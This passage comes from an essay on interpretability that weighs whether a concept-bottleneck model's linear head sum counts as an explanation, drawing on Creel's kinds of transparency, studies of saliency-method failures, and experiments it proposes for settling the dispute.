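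So the objection refutes the claim that a partial explanation is no explanation, but it does not refute a more modest version of the relocation view. We can stop at a concept if we have good evidence of what the concept responds to. We often have such evidence when doctors report crackling, but we don't have it for a new network's activations.

### Different questions, different explanations

Perhaps the dispute persists because people ask for explanations for different purposes. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know about a program:

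- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries it out.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware.

A person can have any of these without the others. For example, scientists might understand a telescope's software perfectly and still get bad data because cosmic rays flipped bits in its memory. By these definitions, the cherry head is functionally transparent and its backbone isn't, even if someone records every number the backbone computes for a photo. Creel says that one can trace how each neuron in a neural network responds to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly.

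Creel recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency the task requires. For example, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues fits a small linear model around one prediction, and can give a doctor a short list of symptoms behind a diagnosis of flu. The original system never computed that list, so it would be of little use to an engineer looking for a fault in the system. Creel still counts the list as functional transparency, because it describes which features mattered to this decision. Rudin would refuse to call it an explanation. They largely agree about what the method does, so much of their disagreement is about the word "explanation".

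Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reaches a similar position from the failures of existing methods. For image, text and graph models alike, researchers introduced an explanation method with simple demonstrations, others found it unreliable, and later tests gave conflicting results. In one of these tests, many saliency methods produced sensible-looking outlines of a handwritten zero even for a network trained on random labels. Chaszczewicz concludes that these methods have no guarantee that holds for every task.

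If so, a guarantee should specify the task it covers. Lipton asks anyone who claims a model is interpretable to say which definition they are using, and Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee for Steerling to specified attributions and interventions. A specific guarantee is better than a vague claim that a model is interpretable. It also leaves room for the guarantee that a linear head's sum correctly predicts the effects of edits to the head's inputs. A sum over components in earlier layers doesn't come with this guarantee, because later layers may react to the edit, as they do in self-repair.

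The weakness of this position is that people often don't know in advance which question to ask. In Creel's example, researchers at Google generated images that their classifier would recognize as dumbbells, and the images included parts of arms, apparently because the network had seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them. Creel thinks the engineers would probably not have discovered this from the classifier's successes alone. A guarantee about the head would not have helped either, since nobody had thought to ask about arms.

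The plots covered everything the pneumonia model did with chest pain as an input, so they showed that chest pain lowered the predicted risk even though nobody had asked about it. Guarantees for specified queries work well when someone can list the important queries. To find surprises, people need either a model they can read in full or a large and varied set of tests.

### Where the positions part

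Much of the disagreement disappears once people say what they want to know, and whether to call the sum "an explanation" is partly a choice of words. But the positions also lead to different predictions, which experiments could test.

| Disputed point | Experiment | Result if the sum is enough | Result if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the named concepts carry everything that matters? | Keep the named activations and replace everything else the head receives with values from another input | The output stays the same | The output changes |
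| Does an activation mean what its name says? | Change the named thing and its surroundings separately | Only the first change affects the activation | Both changes affect it |
| Can people predict the model's response to a changed input from the sum? | Show one group the sum, and another group the sum and what activates each concept | Both groups predict equally well | The second group does better |
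| Can people list the important questions in advance? | Hide a flaw in the backbone and give auditors only the guaranteed attributions | They find the flaw | They miss it |

A strict bottleneck passes the first test by design because the head receives only the bottleneck's output. Steerling's result is uncertain because Guide Labs removed the leftover but not the unknown concepts.

The masking experiments of Raman and colleagues are a version of the second test. The bird classifiers did badly, and models trained on everyday scenes did somewhat better.

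The study by Wong and colleagues, in which people relied on pictures of what activates each feature, comes closest to the third test. But the features had no names, which makes the comparison unfair to concept bottlenecks. A fairer version would give both groups the names and show the pictures to only one group.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a test similar to the fourth, using attention heat maps, and their three students missed the flaw. Three students is a very small sample, and heat maps are a worse guide than full contributions, but full contributions would not have revealed the LSTM's use of pronouns either.
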